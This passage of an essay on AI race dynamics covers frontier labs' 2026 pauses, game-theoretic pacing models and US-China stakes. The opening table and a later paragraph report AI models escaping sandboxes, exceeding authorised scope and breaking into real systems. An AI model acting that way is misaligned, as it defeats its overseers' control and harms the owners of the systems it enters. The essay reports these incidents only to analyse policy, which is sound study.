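|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training | A model escaped its sandbox |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough |
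| November | Anthropic | Full internal use of a frontier model | More testing and stronger monitoring |

The companies in the table slowed down because they had learned something about the danger. None of the reasons listed concerns a rival that had fallen behind or lost interest. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can explain this. In their example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a firm that thinks the effective hazard is 0.4 will not pace permanently with an equal rival. If an accident raises its estimate to 1.1, it should slow down for a while even if it expects its rival to race forever.

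The pauses count against the idea that developers can be cautious only when they have a comfortable lead. They also count against a crude version of the opposing argument, that a developer who expects AI to decide the future never holds back. But they were weak tests of both ideas. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that is level with its only rival lowers its chance of winning from 50% to about 47% if it alone waits six weeks. A developer convinced that AI will decide the future could accept that loss and still refuse to wait a year.

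A company that stops after an accident may have been going too fast before it. CyberScoop reported that by the end of the summer, models from several companies, including Google and Meta, had escaped test environments, and some had broken into real systems. Miles Brundage had already argued that commercial rivalry was leading companies to cut corners, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

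The companies may also have had other motives. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan. A break in training could have freed chips for paying customers. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, but it may have lost less by pausing then than it would have at another time.

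Both companies wanted their rivals to slow down as well. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include speed limits and slow work at the frontier. OpenAI wants shared safety thresholds, partly so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. It complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow similar standards.

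OpenAI also plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Publishing this would help outsiders check whether a laboratory had reached a threshold. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, making capabilities public often adds danger when the competitors are close, so publishing such figures would be safer once the thresholds bind everyone.

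### How much China wants to win

The people who run OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to be enormously important, so the companies' pauses do not show how unequal beliefs affect a race. The United States and China may offer a better test.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's official plans fit this view. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 mainly aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A government that saw AI as a very useful product would want this. In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build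 human-level AI first.

China also shows signs of becoming more convinced that the prize is large. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Mint reported that a senior official called AI the main battleground with the United States, which implies that the official sees it as more than a useful product.

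Chinese companies also work hard to catch up. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's first one. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. But copying is cheap, so even a company that wanted only a good product would have reason to do it.

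The evidence suggests that the difference is real but shrinking. The evidence is stronger for official plans than for private beliefs, and we can't infer what Xi Jinping thinks from a company's ambitions. A plan to spread AI widely also doesn't rule out a separate effort to build superintelligence.

If China's leaders did become convinced while behind, they could attack the front-runner, an option the race models leave out. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter here even if those beliefs are wrong. A state might strike or sabotage data centres if it feared that AI would neutralise its nuclear deterrent, though James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI could do this to a well-prepared nuclear force. Mueller's remedies include protecting the sites, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival, for example by offering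 access to some of the technology.

### What American officials have said about slowing down

If American officials thought China was less convinced about the prize than they were, they could treat this as a reason to slow down. Arbel and Tokson quote the statements below, except for Trump's, which Rendall and colleagues quote.

| Date | Speaker or document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | The United States will beat China by innovating faster, without European-style rules |
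| May 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | A pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI |
| July 2025 | White House AI Action Plan | The country is in a race for global dominance, and its main goal is to win |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" |
| September 2026 | President Donald Trump | Whoever wins AI wins, and the United States leads and will continue to lead |

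No official argued in these statements that Chinese doubts about superintelligence gave the United States more time. Vance assumes that China would continue if the United States paused. Trump's statement is more telling because he thinks his country is ahead, and he wants to keep the lead without suggesting that it be used to allow more caution. The favourites in March and Sahm's experiment similarly kept trying when their opponents cut back.

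This is probably the closest real case to a convinced leader and a less convinced laggard, and the leader has not eased off. It still can't show that leaders ignore a rival's disinterest, because these officials may not believe that China is less interested. They may also be exaggerating China's determination because they want support for lighter regulation. And the government leaves most decisions about how carefully to test models to the companies, at least for now.

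Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both sides respond to an accident, but it would not commit either to a slower pace.

American policy could also change how much China wants to win. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. In the race with known capabilities, if an American speed-up doubled China's stake from 0.4 to 0.8, the lead would also have to double to keep the leader's safety level unchanged.

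Arbel and Tokson doubt that speed would widen the lead at all, because AI methods spread so quickly that a breakthrough often helps competitors catch up. They accept that leads in some other technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and practical experience as well as ideas.

### Believers who fear the technology

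The AI industry's best-known believers in a huge prize also see the danger, so they don't fit the idea of a reckless believer. Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty, but also serious risks. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

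Expecting both more good and more harm can lower a developer's stake, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 0.5 to 0.375. But Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. For a developer who holds this view, the stake depends on the rival. With the earlier figures, it might be 0.375 against another American laboratory and 0.625 against an authoritarian state whose success the developer fears.

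If this developer were 0.3 behind, an American leader could maintain a safety level of 0.8, while an authoritarian leader could maintain only 0.48. The same developer could therefore compete more dangerously against an authoritarian rival than against an American one. Amodei's proposals follow similar reasoning. He wants companies and democratic governments to set a slower pace together, and to coordinate with China on safety while keeping limits on its access to chips. Those limits are meant to preserve the lead that would make a slower pace possible.

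OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but this preference only rules out accepting a certain disaster. We can't tell from it whether the company would go ahead with a 5% or a 20% chance of one, which is the choice it is more likely to face. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves the same question open.

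Fear of the technology can make a developer hurry if it thinks its rivals are more careless than it is. Suppose a developer has a stake of only 0.1, so it cares little about who wins, and expects its rival's AI to have a safety level of 0.5. Losing would be worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so it would rather win with any safety level above 0.45. If it expected the rival's level to be 0.9, it would accept far less risk and refuse to go below 0.81.

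Amodei says this does not describe Anthropic. He says its "Race to the Top" means setting an example that others copy, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the example works better when Anthropic leads and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence and drawing others in, even though it could set an example from second place.

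Hegseth's position is closer to the usual picture of a reckless believer. He and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but an accident that made AI look more dangerous would give Amodei a reason to wait. It would probably matter less to Hegseth, who considers being slow more dangerous than AI that does not reliably do what people intend.
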